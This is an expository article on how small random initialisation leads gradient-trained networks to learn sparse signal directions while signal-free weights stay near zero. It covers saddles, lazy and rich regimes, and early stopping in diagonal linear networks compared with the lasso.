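# How small random initialisation lets gradient-trained networks learn sparse signal, and why signal-free weight directions stay near zero

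## What does it mean for a network to start near zero?

Small initialisation means starting to train a neural network from weights so close to zero that its output is also close to zero. Often the error hardly changes at first, then drops as a few combinations of weights grow quickly, while most others stay roughly where they began. Theorists took an interest because modern networks often have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. Many settings of those weights fit equally well, and starting near zero seems to steer training towards the simpler ones.

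### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the products and, in most networks, passes the sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result becomes an input to the next layer. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reduce deep learning to four components: an architecture, a dataset, an objective, and an update rule with its starting point. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write. Anyone can record every weight at every step, and learning is hard to understand only because the components interact in complicated ways.

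The loss, or objective, measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Theorists mostly use squared error, which is half the average of (f(x) − y)², where x is an input, f(x) the network's output and y the target. The training loss averages over the training examples, while the population loss averages over all possible examples, weighted by their probability. A network can drive its training loss to zero and still do badly on new examples. Nobody can compute the population loss for photographs or English text, but theorists can compute it when they choose the data distribution themselves, and much of the theory of small initialisation starts from this case.

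Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight in the list θ, and every step moves each weight against its slope:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the gradient on the full dataset at every step would be slow, so engineers usually run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient for each step from a small random batch of examples. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) treats SGD as ordinary gradient descent plus a noise term whose average is zero. The noise can still have a lasting effect because its square does not average to zero.

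As the step size η shrinks towards zero, the path of gradient descent approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, the solution of the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use gradient flow to approximate both gradient descent and SGD with small enough steps. It is much easier to solve than either, but it leaves out the effects of step size and noise.

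### Three coordinates out of a thousand

Suppose each input has 1,000 coordinates and the target depends on three of them:

y = 2x₁ + x₂ + ½x₃

The other 997 do not affect y. Such a target is a sparse signal. Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2019), in *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery*, state the general problem as recovering d coefficients, only k of them nonzero, from n examples, where n is smaller than d. With 400 examples, the case above has 400 equations for 1,000 unknowns. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and nearly all of them put some weight on irrelevant coordinates.

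Suppose the coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Then the population average of y·x₁ is 2, of y·x₂ is 1, of y·x₃ is ½, and of y times any other coordinate is 0. A signal direction is a direction in weight space whose growth lowers the population loss because it correlates with the target. A direction is signal-free if the target does not depend on it and has zero average correlation with it. Both conditions are needed because a target such as y = x₁x₂ depends on x₁ but has zero average correlation with x₁ alone. In our three-signal example, each coordinate gives one direction. When a neuron connects to all the inputs, a direction is a pattern of incoming weights, which is a vector in the 1,000-dimensional input space, and any vector perpendicular to the first three axes is signal-free.

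The word "population" matters in these definitions because sample averages are noisy. On a sample of 400 examples, the average of y·xᵢ for an irrelevant coordinate is a random number of typical size 0.11. The largest of the 997 such averages will probably be near 0.4, not far below the ½ for x₃.

### Why a product of weights behaves differently

Ordinary linear regression fits the example with one weight per coordinate, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀. Write gᵢ for the average of (y − f(x))·xᵢ, the correlation between the remaining error and coordinate i. Gradient descent then gives

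wᵢ ← wᵢ + ηgᵢ

The size of wᵢ affects its update only through the remaining error, which is about y when the weights are near zero. So even a weight that starts at exactly zero moves on the first step. With η = 0.01, for example, w₁ goes from 0 to 0.02.

Now write each coefficient as a square, wᵢ = uᵢ², and train uᵢ instead. The model can express the same (non-negative) coefficients as before, but the chain rule multiplies the slope by 2uᵢ, and the update becomes

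uᵢ ← uᵢ + 2ηgᵢuᵢ = (1 + 2ηgᵢ)uᵢ

This update is multiplicative, so at the start u₁ grows by 4% a step whatever its size, and the growth compounds. A u₁ of 0.1 gains 0.004 in one step, a u₁ of 0.001 gains 0.00004, and a u₁ of zero never grows. From u₁ = 0.001, a hundred steps on the population loss bring the coefficient w₁ to only about 0.0025, whereas direct training would have brought it to 1.27. Another hundred steps bring w₁ to about 1.5.

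Squares cannot be negative, so theorists who want coefficients of either sign use wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Gradient descent multiplies uᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ, so one grows as the other shrinks. The squares are a convenience, and the essential feature is the multiplication of weights. Even, Pesme and colleagues prove in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) that SGD on a product of two weights, u·v, passes through the same coefficients as SGD on half a difference of squares, given matching starting points. Linear regression with each coefficient written as such a product is called a diagonal linear network, because each input coordinate has its own path to the output through two weights in a row. Real networks mix their coordinates, but they also multiply the weights of one layer by those of the next.

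### The saddle at zero

The smallest network with a product of weights is f(x) = a·w·x. With the target y = x and inputs of variance one, its population loss is ½(1 − aw)², which is ½ at the origin. As we move away from the origin, the loss rises if a and w have opposite signs. If they have the same sign, it falls until it reaches zero on one of the two branches of the curve aw = 1. The origin is a saddle, a point with zero gradient from which the loss falls in some directions and not in others, like the top of a mountain pass.

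Near the saddle at the origin, the gradient is roughly proportional to the distance from the saddle, so gradient descent changes the weights multiplicatively. A network that starts half as far from the origin in the same direction therefore initially moves about half as fast. The loss falls faster in directions that correlate more strongly with the target.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, exactly solve a version of this model in which w is a vector of many input weights. Gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every start. The exceptions, which in the two-weight landscape form the line a = −w, lead to saddles. Kunin (2025), in *An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, a talk at Oxford, credits Baldi and Hornik (1989) with proving that, for the squared error of a linear network with one hidden layer, every point where the gradient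 is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle.

Adding layers makes the loss flatter near the origin. For a product of three weights, abc, every second derivative of the loss is zero at the origin, and the first term that can move the weights away is third order. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, call the origin of such a network a degenerate saddle. Each small layer weakens the gradient as it passes back through the network, so the loss plateaus for a long time even when the target correlates well with the inputs.

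### Why the start is random

Weights that start at exactly zero stay on the saddle. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for a single hidden neuron trained with SGD. If the neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias (a constant it adds to the weighted sum of its inputs) are all zero, they remain zero for any step size, batch size and sequence of batches. The proof requires an activation function that maps zero to zero, as ReLU and tanh do.

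Starting away from zero is not enough if all neurons in a layer start alike. Two neurons with the same incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias compute the same output and receive the same gradient, so they get the same update. Chen and colleagues show that they remain identical throughout training. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes how, after an all-zero start, a layer of any width behaves as if it had a single neuron. Drawing each weight at random makes the neurons differ, which is usually called symmetry breaking.

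The randomness need not come at the start. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) reports experiments on a network initialised with almost all of its weights at zero and identical features throughout. Training failed when the computation was fully deterministic, but a little dropout (switching off random units during training) or the rounding differences of a graphics processor was enough for the network to match the accuracy of a standard random start. The network was still more fragile, and it failed completely at high learning rates. Diagonal linear networks don't need this randomness because each neuron receives a different input coordinate, so all the weights can begin at the same small α, the initialisation scale.

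### Lazy and rich

The size of α qualitatively changes training, as the model w = u² − v² shows. Suppose u and v both start at α, so the output is zero, and the coefficient w must reach 1. With α = 10, u only has to rise to 10.025 and v to fall to 9.975, a change of 0.25%. With α = 0.01, u must grow about a hundredfold and v must shrink by about the same factor. Each step changes w by roughly 4ηg(u² + v²). With the large start, u² + v² stays close to 200, so training is effectively ordinary additive regression with a larger step. With the small start, u² + v² climbs from 0.0002 to about 1, so growth compounds as described on the previous pages.

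Chizat and colleagues called the first kind of behaviour lazy training. The network stays close to its linearisation, the straight-line approximation to it around its starting weights, throughout training. By their rough test, training is lazy when one small step reduces the loss by a much larger fraction than it changes the network's sensitivity to its weights. In the rich regime, the weights move far relative to their start, and the features, the intermediate quantities from which the network computes its answer, change with them. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, list "active", "adaptive" and "feature-learning" as other names for this regime, and show that α also affects which of the many perfect fits training reaches.

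The lazy regime was first found in very wide networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied a quantity that measures how a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. They proved that this quantity stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. Each hidden neuron's activity barely changes, but the many small changes add up to a large change in the output. Chizat and colleagues then argued that the lazy regime depends on the scale of the model rather than its width. Simon and colleagues reproduce their demonstration with a network of 200 ReLU neurons trained to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and aligned with the three target directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved. In a 100-dimensional version, Chizat and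 colleagues found that error on new data increased with the size of the starting weights. They also found that convolutional image classifiers lost accuracy when pushed into the lazy regime.

The theory of small initialisation requires weights small enough for the network to start near the saddle. An output near zero does not by itself put a network in the rich regime. For example, a network that starts at u = v = 10 has an output of exactly zero because two large contributions cancel. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) accordingly describes small initial outputs as necessary for feature learning.

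How small the starting weights must be to count as near zero depends on the network's width. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) studies deep linear networks whose starting weights have variance width^(−γ). A very wide network starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle when γ is below 1, but close to a saddle and far from any minimum when γ is above 1. At a width of 10,000, the dividing line of γ = 1 corresponds to weights of typical size 0.01, so a network whose weights look tiny may still train lazily.

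The balance between layers also matters. Gradient flow on the a·w·x model keeps the difference a² − w² fixed, so any initial imbalance between the layers persists throughout training. Kunin and colleagues found that in linear networks only balanced layers give rapid rich learning. In two-layer ReLU networks with a small overall scale, the neurons aligned strongly with the target directions when the output weights started larger than the input weights, but did not align when the input weights started larger.

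## What decides whether a weight direction leaves zero?

For squared error, the population loss is a sum of three averages:

L = ½E[y²] − E[y f] + ½E[f²]

Here E is the average over the data distribution. The term ½E[y²] does not depend on the weights. The term −E[y f] falls as the output becomes more correlated with the target, and ½E[f²] rises as the output gets larger, whatever the target is. If the network's output is a product of two weights of size α, it has size α², so E[y f] is at most of order α² and E[f²] is of order α⁴. For α = 0.001, those orders are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². Until the output has grown, gradient descent in effect just increases E[y f].

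In such a network −E[y f] is second order in the weights, and it is the averaged quadratic term of the loss. The averaging matters. Take the three-signal target y = 2x₁ + x₂ + ½x₃ again. On a single example the product y·x₅₀₀ has a typical size of 2.3, so that example pushes on the weight for x₅₀₀ even though the target ignores it. Over the whole distribution these pushes cancel. (Minibatches cancel them only on average, and the mean square of the leftover noise is a separate term.)

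Near zero, the neurons also move almost independently, because they influence one another only through the remaining error y − f, which is roughly y while f is small. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) call the correlation between a neuron's output and the remaining error the neuron's utility. They approximate early training by having each small neuron move to increase its own utility. So we only need to find which directions raise a single neuron's correlation with the target.

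### Linear neurons and the vector E[y x]

Take one linear neuron, f(x) = a(w·x), with both a and w trained. Its correlation with the target is E[y f] = a(w·u), where u = E[y x] is the vector of correlations between the target and each input. While f is small, gradient flow gives

dw/dt = a u,  da/dt = w·u

We can split w into a component p along u and a remainder w⊥ perpendicular to u. The equations become dp/dt = Γa and da/dt = Γp, where Γ is the length of u, so a + p grows like e^(Γt) and a − p shrinks like e^(−Γt). At this order, dw⊥/dt = 0, so the remainder stays constant.

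For the three-signal target, u = (2, 1, ½, 0, …, 0) and Γ is about 2.3. If a starts at 0.001 and w starts as a random vector of length 0.001, then a and p both reach 0.1 at about t = 2.3, while w⊥ still has a length of about 0.001. A diagonal network would grow the three coefficients at different rates, but the fully connected neuron has only one growing direction, so the weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ grow together in the proportions 2 : 1 : ½. The weights along the 999 directions perpendicular to u barely change.

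The ½E[f²] part of the loss takes effect later. If the inputs are independent with variance one, it adds −a²w⊥ to the equation for w⊥, which pulls w⊥ towards zero. In a layer of many neurons, the term for neuron i is instead −aᵢ Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ⊥. These terms can lower the total squared size of the perpendicular weights but never raise it. They remove only the combination Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ⊥, which is the one that affects the output. Once the output weights have settled, the other combinations stay at roughly their starting size. A wide trained network can therefore contain many small random weights that don't affect its output.

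When inputs are correlated, a weight can grow even if the target does not depend on its input. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (2026) gives the flow of the first layer as the output weights times a difference, which is the input-output correlation minus the product of the network's current coefficients and the input covariance. If y = x₁ and x₂ has correlation 0.5 with x₁, the input-output correlation is u = (1, 0.5), so the neuron initially grows a coefficient on x₂ half as large as the one on x₁. The covariance term later removes the coefficient on x₂. A signal-free direction must therefore have zero correlation with the target as well as no influence on it.

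Smooth activations with a positive slope at zero, such as tanh, are almost linear while the weights are small, so u also determines how the weights first grow. Rawal and DeWeese split the target into its best linear fit and a remainder, and show that only the linear fit drives the first escape. If the target is built from several nonlinear features, they therefore grow together, with a common amplitude and in proportions set in advance by the target and the input covariance. They can partly cancel if their linear parts point in opposing directions. The theory requires Γ > 0, which fails for a target such as y = x₁x₂, where every entry of E[y x] is zero and the linear analysis predicts no growth in any direction.

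### A quadratic neuron and the matrix E[y x xᵀ]

A neuron that squares its weighted sum can pick up x₁x₂. Let f(x) = (w·x)², with the output weight fixed at 1. Then

E[y f] = wᵀC w, where C = E[y x xᵀ]

C is a table with one row and one column per input, and its entry in row i and column j is the average of y·xᵢ·xⱼ. For y = x₁x₂ and independent standard Gaussian inputs, the only nonzero entries are the two that pair x₁ with x₂, and both equal 1. The eigenvectors of C are the directions that C only rescales. It multiplies (1, 1, 0, …)/√2 by +1, (1, −1, 0, …)/√2 by −1, and every direction perpendicular to those two by 0.

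For Gaussian inputs E[f²] = 3|w|⁴, so the full gradient flow is

dw/dt = 2C w − 6|w|²w

The term 2Cw, which comes from E[y f], makes the component of w along (1, 1)/√2 grow like e^(2t) and the component along (1, −1)/√2 shrink like e^(−2t). Only the term −6|w|²w changes the components along the remaining 998 directions.

With d = 1,000 inputs and a random starting vector of length α = 0.001, the growing component starts near α/√d, or about 0.00003, because a random vector spreads its length over all the directions. It has to grow about 3,200-fold to reach 0.1. Since ln(3,200)/2 ≈ 4.0, that happens at t ≈ 4.0. The signal-free part has by then lost about 2% of its length and is still close to 0.001. The equation has an exact solution, which gives the same quantities for larger starts:

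| Starting length α | Growing component at the start | Time when it reaches 0.1 | Length of the signal-free part at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00003 | 4.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 2.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 0.24 |

When the signal component of w reaches 0.1, it is a hundred times as large as the signal-free part if α = 0.001, but less than half as large if α = 1. At α = 1 the neuron's initial output is too big, so training first shrinks w in every direction, and the signal component dips to about 0.025 before it rises.

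The starting length does not change the relative growth. The term −6|w|²w shrinks all components by the same factor, so the ratio of the growing component to the signal-free part is e^(2t)/√d for every α in the table. A small start gives that ratio longer to grow before the output becomes large enough to matter. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) relies on a similar fact in deeper networks. In suitably rescaled time, the weights take equally long to settle on an escape direction whatever their starting scale, so a small enough start keeps the output small until they settle.

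The neuron cannot fit x₁x₂ exactly on its own. It settles at |w|² = ⅓, where it computes (x₁ + x₂)²/6 and has cut the loss from ½ to ⅓. The signal-free part of its weights then decays like e^(−2t). An exact fit needs a second neuron with output weight −1, because x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The negative output weight flips the sign of the growth term, so that neuron grows along (1, −1)/√2. An eigenvalue's size therefore matters more than its sign, provided the layer contains output weights of both signs. A ReLU neuron can also pick up x₁x₂, but its kink at zero rules out this expansion, so it needs a different proof.

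### Power iteration

In discrete steps, and while |w| is small, gradient descent on the quadratic neuron is

w ← (I + 2ηC) w

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying a random vector by the same matrix over and over is a standard way to find the matrix's leading eigenvector, and numerical analysts call it power iteration. Small-start training of this neuron runs power iteration on C without anyone having programmed it.

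Before the current work on feature learning, *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (2021) showed that the first steps of gradient descent from small random weights behave like power iteration in low-rank matrix reconstruction. The iteration acts on a matrix that statisticians already used to compute good starting points. *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (2026) describes a similar result for targets that depend on a few hidden directions. In that setting, layer-wise gradient descent near initialisation acts much like power iteration on a local Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and recovers the hidden directions.

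Long (2026), in *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank*, studies a layer of quadratic neurons with output weights fixed at 1, trained on a finite dataset. From a small start, gradient flow first follows the eigenvector of C with the largest positive eigenvalue and approaches a solution that uses only that direction. The proof assumes that C has no zero eigenvalues and that its two largest eigenvalues are positive and unequal. If they were equal, the random start would determine the mixture of their eigenvectors.

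Power iteration also amplifies signal-free directions if C is computed from a target with a positive mean. For example, if y = x₁², C has eigenvalue 3 along x₁ and eigenvalue 1 in every other direction, because y averages 1 and any neuron with a positive output helps fit a target with a positive mean. Starting from α = 0.001 with 1,000 inputs, the x₁ component reaches 0.1 at about t = 1.3, but by then the signal-free part has grown about fifteenfold, to 0.015. Subtracting the mean from the target prevents this growth, since C then has eigenvalue 2 along x₁ and 0 elsewhere.

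The error can regain a nonzero mean during training. After a single positive neuron has learned (x₁ + x₂)²/6, the remaining error on y = x₁x₂ has mean −⅓. A small neuron with output weight −1 would then grow along (1, −1)/√2 like e^(8t/3), but also along every signal-free direction like e^(2t/3). *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this by subtracting |w|², the neuron's average output, from (w·x)², so the mean of the target no longer affects growth at any stage.

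### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Most activations have both a slope and a curvature at zero, and then u and C act together. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, work this out for networks of any depth. They train one layer at a time, and write z for the output of the layer below (for the first layer, z is just the input x). While a neuron's weights w are small, the slope of its activation at w·z is approximately c₀ + c₁(w·z), where c₀ is the slope at zero and c₁ the curvature. Putting this into the gradient gives the update

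w ← w + η b (c₀ E[y z] + c₁ E[y z zᵀ] w)

where b is the neuron's effective output weight, the product of everything between that neuron and the network's output. E[y z] pushes all the neurons of a layer along one line at a constant rate, even from exactly zero. E[y z zᵀ] multiplies the weights they already have, and can pick out many directions. The quadratic neuron is the case c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 2.

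Because b is random and may have either sign, the directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value grow fastest. Dandi and colleagues use this to construct Neural LoFi, an algorithm that never runs gradient descent on the hidden layers. For each layer, it computes E[y z] and E[y z zᵀ] from the training data, keeps the leading eigenvectors, projects the data onto them, and passes the result through a random nonlinear layer before moving to the next. It fits only the output layer in the ordinary way.

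When a target depends on a few directions of a Gaussian input and its centred C is nonzero, the same matrix also gives the order in which gradient descent learns those directions. Dandi and colleagues estimate that a direction with eigenvalue λ escapes after a time of about log(d)/λ, so stronger directions are learned first. They rely on *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025), which studies a target made of many squared directions with decreasing strengths. That paper proves that, in the limit of large d, a quadratic network's overlap with each direction jumps from about 0 to about 1 at a time proportional to log(d) divided by that direction's strength.

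The log(d) measures how badly a random start is aligned. In the x₁x₂ example, the growing component takes t = ln(1,000)/4 ≈ 1.7 to catch up with the signal-free part, then another 2.3 to become a hundred times larger. Changing d affects only the first time, and changing α affects only the second. The two times add up to the 4.0 in the table.

Dandi and colleagues compared Neural LoFi with gradient descent at classifying images as animals or vehicles, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent with little data or early in training, for both fully connected and convolutional networks, but gradient descent overtook it with more data and more steps. The researchers also trained a four-layer network by gradient descent and measured how far its main features overlapped with those that Neural LoFi selected. The overlap rose in steps, one layer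 after another, when they trained the layers in turn, but the clean steps disappeared when they trained all layers together. When they applied Neural LoFi directly to image pixels, its eigenvectors included a colour detector and several edge detectors, similar to the filters that trained convolutional networks usually develop.

The proof covers less than the experiments suggest. It keeps the output layer fixed, requires an activation with three derivatives (which excludes ReLU), and assumes each layer's starting weights are vanishingly small compared with those of the layer below. It also covers each layer only while its weights stay within a constant multiple of their starting size, so it does not cover the exponential growth by a factor of hundreds that makes one eigenvector dominate. Dandi and colleagues therefore present the wider picture as a hypothesis.

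They offer another reason to expect the quadratic term to matter, which does not require tiny weights. The averaged gradient can be expanded by degree, starting with E[y z] and E[y z zᵀ], with later terms involving products of more inputs. If the layer's input has m effective degrees of freedom, there are on the order of m^k patterns of degree k, and a random neuron has a squared overlap of about m^(−k) with any particular one. Higher-degree interactions can therefore nearly vanish from the average even when they are strong on individual examples. On CIFAR-10, the measured correlations fell with degree in every layer they tested. This supports the assumption for that dataset, but it remains an assumption for data in general.

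How much ½E[f²] matters early in training depends on the size of the output weight. If the output weight is fixed at 1 and the activation has a slope at zero, then f is first order in w, and E[f²] is the same order in w as the C term. In this case, Dandi and colleagues find that the matrix multiplying w is c₁E[y z zᵀ] − c₀²E[z zᵀ]. A direction with no signal then decays exponentially from the start, instead of staying at its initial size until the output has grown.

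### When the quadratic term is zero

For some combinations of target and activation, no weight direction grows. A network of tanh neurons without biases computes an odd function, one that changes sign when all the inputs do, whereas the target x₁x₂ keeps its sign. The two therefore have zero correlation for every setting of the weights. This leaves only ½E[f²] to act on the weights, and it pulls them towards zero. The same happens to quadratic neurons when the target is y = x₁x₂x₃, for which every entry of C is zero. The pull is extremely weak, because it scales with |w|². A quadratic neuron that starts with length 0.001 would take until t = 250,000 to shrink to half of that. In practice the weights barely move in any direction, so training does not distinguish x₁ from x₅₀₀.

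A neuron that cubes its weighted sum can learn x₁x₂x₃, since E[y(w·x)³] = 6w₁w₂w₃. But w₁ grows at rate 6w₂w₃, so each weight's growth depends on two other tiny weights. If all three weights start at 0.00003, as in the x₁x₂ example, they reach 0.1 at about t = 5,300, compared with t = 4 in that example. The lowest degree at which a target correlates with a Gaussian input is called its information exponent, which is 3 here. Dandi and colleagues note that a single step of their filter recovers no signal in such cases.

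Training the output weight has a similar effect even when C is not zero. For f = a(w·x)², the correlation with the target is a·wᵀCw, which is third order, and the flow while f is small is

dw/dt = 2a C w,  da/dt = wᵀC w

All the second derivatives of the loss vanish at the origin, as they do for a product of three weights. The eigenvectors of C still determine which directions grow, but the rate is now 2aλ, so growth is slow while a is small. For y = x₁x₂ with a and |w| both starting at 0.001 and d = 1,000, the growing component reaches 0.1 at about t = 2,200, roughly 550 times later than with a fixed output weight. The signal-free part is still about 0.001 at that point, so the separation is as good as before. A neuron that starts with positive a turns towards (1, 1)/√2, and one that starts with negative a turns towards (1, −1)/√2.

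*Alternating Gradient Flows*, by Kunin and colleagues, studies networks trained to add two numbers modulo p, where the sum wraps around after p as hours do on a clock. The networks represent each number by a shifted copy of a fixed list of values, and their neurons square their input and have trained output weights. When a neuron's weights are near zero, its utility is a sum of cubic terms, one for each frequency (a wave that repeats a whole number of times around the clock). Kunin and colleagues prove that utility is highest for neurons whose weights are pure cosine waves at the strongest frequency in the list, and that this maximum is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength. In a run with p = 20 and three frequencies of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the frequencies in that order.

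## How does a small start turn unequal growth into a sparse solution?

A direction that grows faster only finishes growing sooner. If every direction kept growing until it had fitted whatever it could, the network would fit the noise as well as the signal. But with a small start, strong coefficients can finish growing while weak ones are still close to zero, and stopping training during this interval gives a sparse model. Diagonal linear networks are simple enough that we can calculate how long the interval lasts.

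### The logistic curve

We start with whitened data, in which the input coordinates have variance one and no correlation with one another on the training examples themselves. (This takes at least as many examples as coordinates.) Each coefficient then trains separately on its own loss, ½(w − w*)², where w* is the value that best fits the data. With w = u², gradient flow gives

du/dt = 2u(w* − w)

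Since dw/dt = 2u · du/dt, the coefficient follows

dw/dt = 4w(w* − w)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for populations that grow exponentially until they run out of room. From a starting value w₀ = α², its solution is

w(t) = w* / (1 + (w*/w₀ − 1)e^(−4w*t))

While w is small it grows like e^(4w*t), and it levels off at w*. It reaches half of w* at

t = ln(w*/w₀ − 1) / (4w*)

Suppose two coordinates matter, with w* = 1 and w* = 0.5. A third is irrelevant, but random errors in the targets give it an apparent w* of 0.1. (Errors with standard deviation 1 over 100 examples typically create spurious coefficients of about that size.) All three start at w₀ = 10⁻⁶, so α = 0.001. The first reaches half its final value at t ≈ 3.5, the second at t ≈ 6.6, and the spurious one only at t ≈ 29. If we stop training at t = 10, the three coefficients are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.00005.

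Ordinary regression has no such moment. If we train w directly from zero, it follows w*(1 − e^(−t)), so the spurious coefficient is always exactly a tenth of the largest one.

### The window for stopping

Say the window opens when the weaker true coefficient reaches 0.45, which is 90% of its value, and closes when the spurious one reaches 0.01. The logistic solution gives both times:

| Starting coefficient w₀ | α | Window opens | Window closes | Spurious coefficient when the window opens |
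|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 7.7 | 23.3 | 0.00002 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 0.0008 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.03 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 0.005 |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.027 |

The two times are equal at w₀ ≈ 0.0024 (α ≈ 0.05), and no stopping time satisfies both criteria for any larger w₀. Making w₀ ten times smaller delays the true coefficient by about 1.2 units of time and the spurious one by about 5.8, because each coefficient's delay is inversely proportional to its w*. Training time grows only logarithmically in 1/w₀, so reducing w₀ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² roughly doubles it.

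For coefficients of either sign we again use w = u² − v², with u and v both starting at α. Gradient flow keeps the product uv fixed at α², and the equation becomes

dw/dt = 4(w* − w)√(w² + 4α⁴)

Now w starts at exactly zero. Once w is much bigger than α², it follows nearly the same logistic curve as before. A negative w* gives the mirror image.

### Restricted isometry

With fewer examples than coordinates, the inputs cannot all be uncorrelated on the sample, so the coefficients interfere with one another. In the three-signal example with 400 examples, the largest correlation between y and an irrelevant coordinate was near 0.4. The targets contain no noise, so this correlation comes entirely from chance correlations with x₁, x₂ and x₃. As the network learns these three, the largest correlation between the residual and an irrelevant coordinate falls, to about 0.19 after x₁ and below 0.1 after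 x₂. Even if the same irrelevant coordinate had the largest correlation at every stage, its coefficient would grow from 10⁻⁶ to only about 0.0002 by t = 6.6, when the coefficient of x₃ is half grown. If the correlation had stayed near 0.4, the coefficient would have reached about 0.03.

Vaškevičius and colleagues turned this into a theorem, using an assumption called the restricted isometry property. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per example and one column per coordinate. The property holds for sparsity k with constant δ if every vector w with at most k nonzero entries satisfies

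(1 − δ)|w|² ≤ |Xw|²/n ≤ (1 + δ)|w|²

Any k columns of the table have nearly the same length and are nearly uncorrelated, even though all d columns together cannot be.

Suppose the true coefficients have k nonzero entries, the largest of size w_max and the smallest of size w_min. Let ν be the largest spurious correlation that the target errors create with any coordinate, and let ε be the accuracy we want. The theorem has four conditions:

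- X has the restricted isometry property for sparsity k + 1, with δ at most a small constant divided by √k (and by a logarithm of the ratio between the largest coefficient and the smallest recoverable one).
- α is at most min(1, ε, ε²) / max((2d + 1)², w_max²), and at most ½√w_min.
- The step size η is at most 1/(20 w_max).
- Training stops after a number of steps of order log(1/α)/(ηm), where m is the largest of w_min, ε and ν.

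At that point, every coefficient outside the true set is at most a constant times √α, and every true coefficient is correct to within a constant times the larger of ν and ε. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the second condition allows α up to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which makes √α 5 × 10⁻⁵. The irrelevant coefficients start at α², about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, so they can grow by a factor of nearly 10¹³ within the bound and still be negligible.

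The 1/√k comes from the interference. At the start, when the network has fitted none of the signal, the interference on a coordinate can be as large as δ√k·w_max. This can exceed a weak true coefficient, in which case an irrelevant coordinate grows and the weak true one shrinks. The proof shows that if δ√k is small enough, the strong coefficients finish growing and the interference fades before either change becomes too large.

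Random inputs have the required property once n is of order k² log(d/k), whereas the lasso, the standard method for sparse regression, needs only about k log(d/k). The proof may require more data than the method needs. In simulations with 5,000 coordinates, Vaškevičius and colleagues found that their method matched the lasso with a number of examples proportional to k. Given enough data, it also beat the lasso when every pair of inputs had correlation 0.5, which violates the assumption.

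Checking restricted isometry for a given table of inputs is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient general method. In *Implicit Sparse Regularization*, Li, Hegde and colleagues (2021) replaced this condition with a bound on the largest correlation between any two columns, which is quick to check. They prove that any stopping time between an explicit lower and upper limit works, and that this window widens in deeper diagonal networks. The number of examples they need still grows like k²(w_max/w_min)².

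### The number of steps as a penalty

The lasso minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A larger penalty λ sets more coefficients to zero. In a diagonal network, training time plays the part of 1/λ. On whitened data, a coefficient escapes by time t if 4w*t exceeds ln(1/α²), so the network has learned the coefficients above the threshold

λ = ln(1/α²) / (4t)

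and has left the others near zero. Vaškevičius and colleagues found the same correspondence in their theorem. The lasso works best with λ of order σ√(log d / n), where σ is the standard deviation of the target errors, and when the true coefficients are near the noise level the best stopping time has ηt/log(1/α) of order one over that quantity.

The lasso subtracts λ from every coefficient it keeps, while the network leaves large coefficients almost unchanged. With α = 0.001 and t = 10, the threshold is 0.35. The network has the values 1.00, 0.50 and 0.00005 from the example above, and the lasso with λ = 0.35 gives 0.65, 0.15 and 0. The lasso's shrinkage remains even when the signal is strong. λ must grow with log d to suppress the spurious coefficients, so the lasso's error grows with the number of irrelevant inputs.

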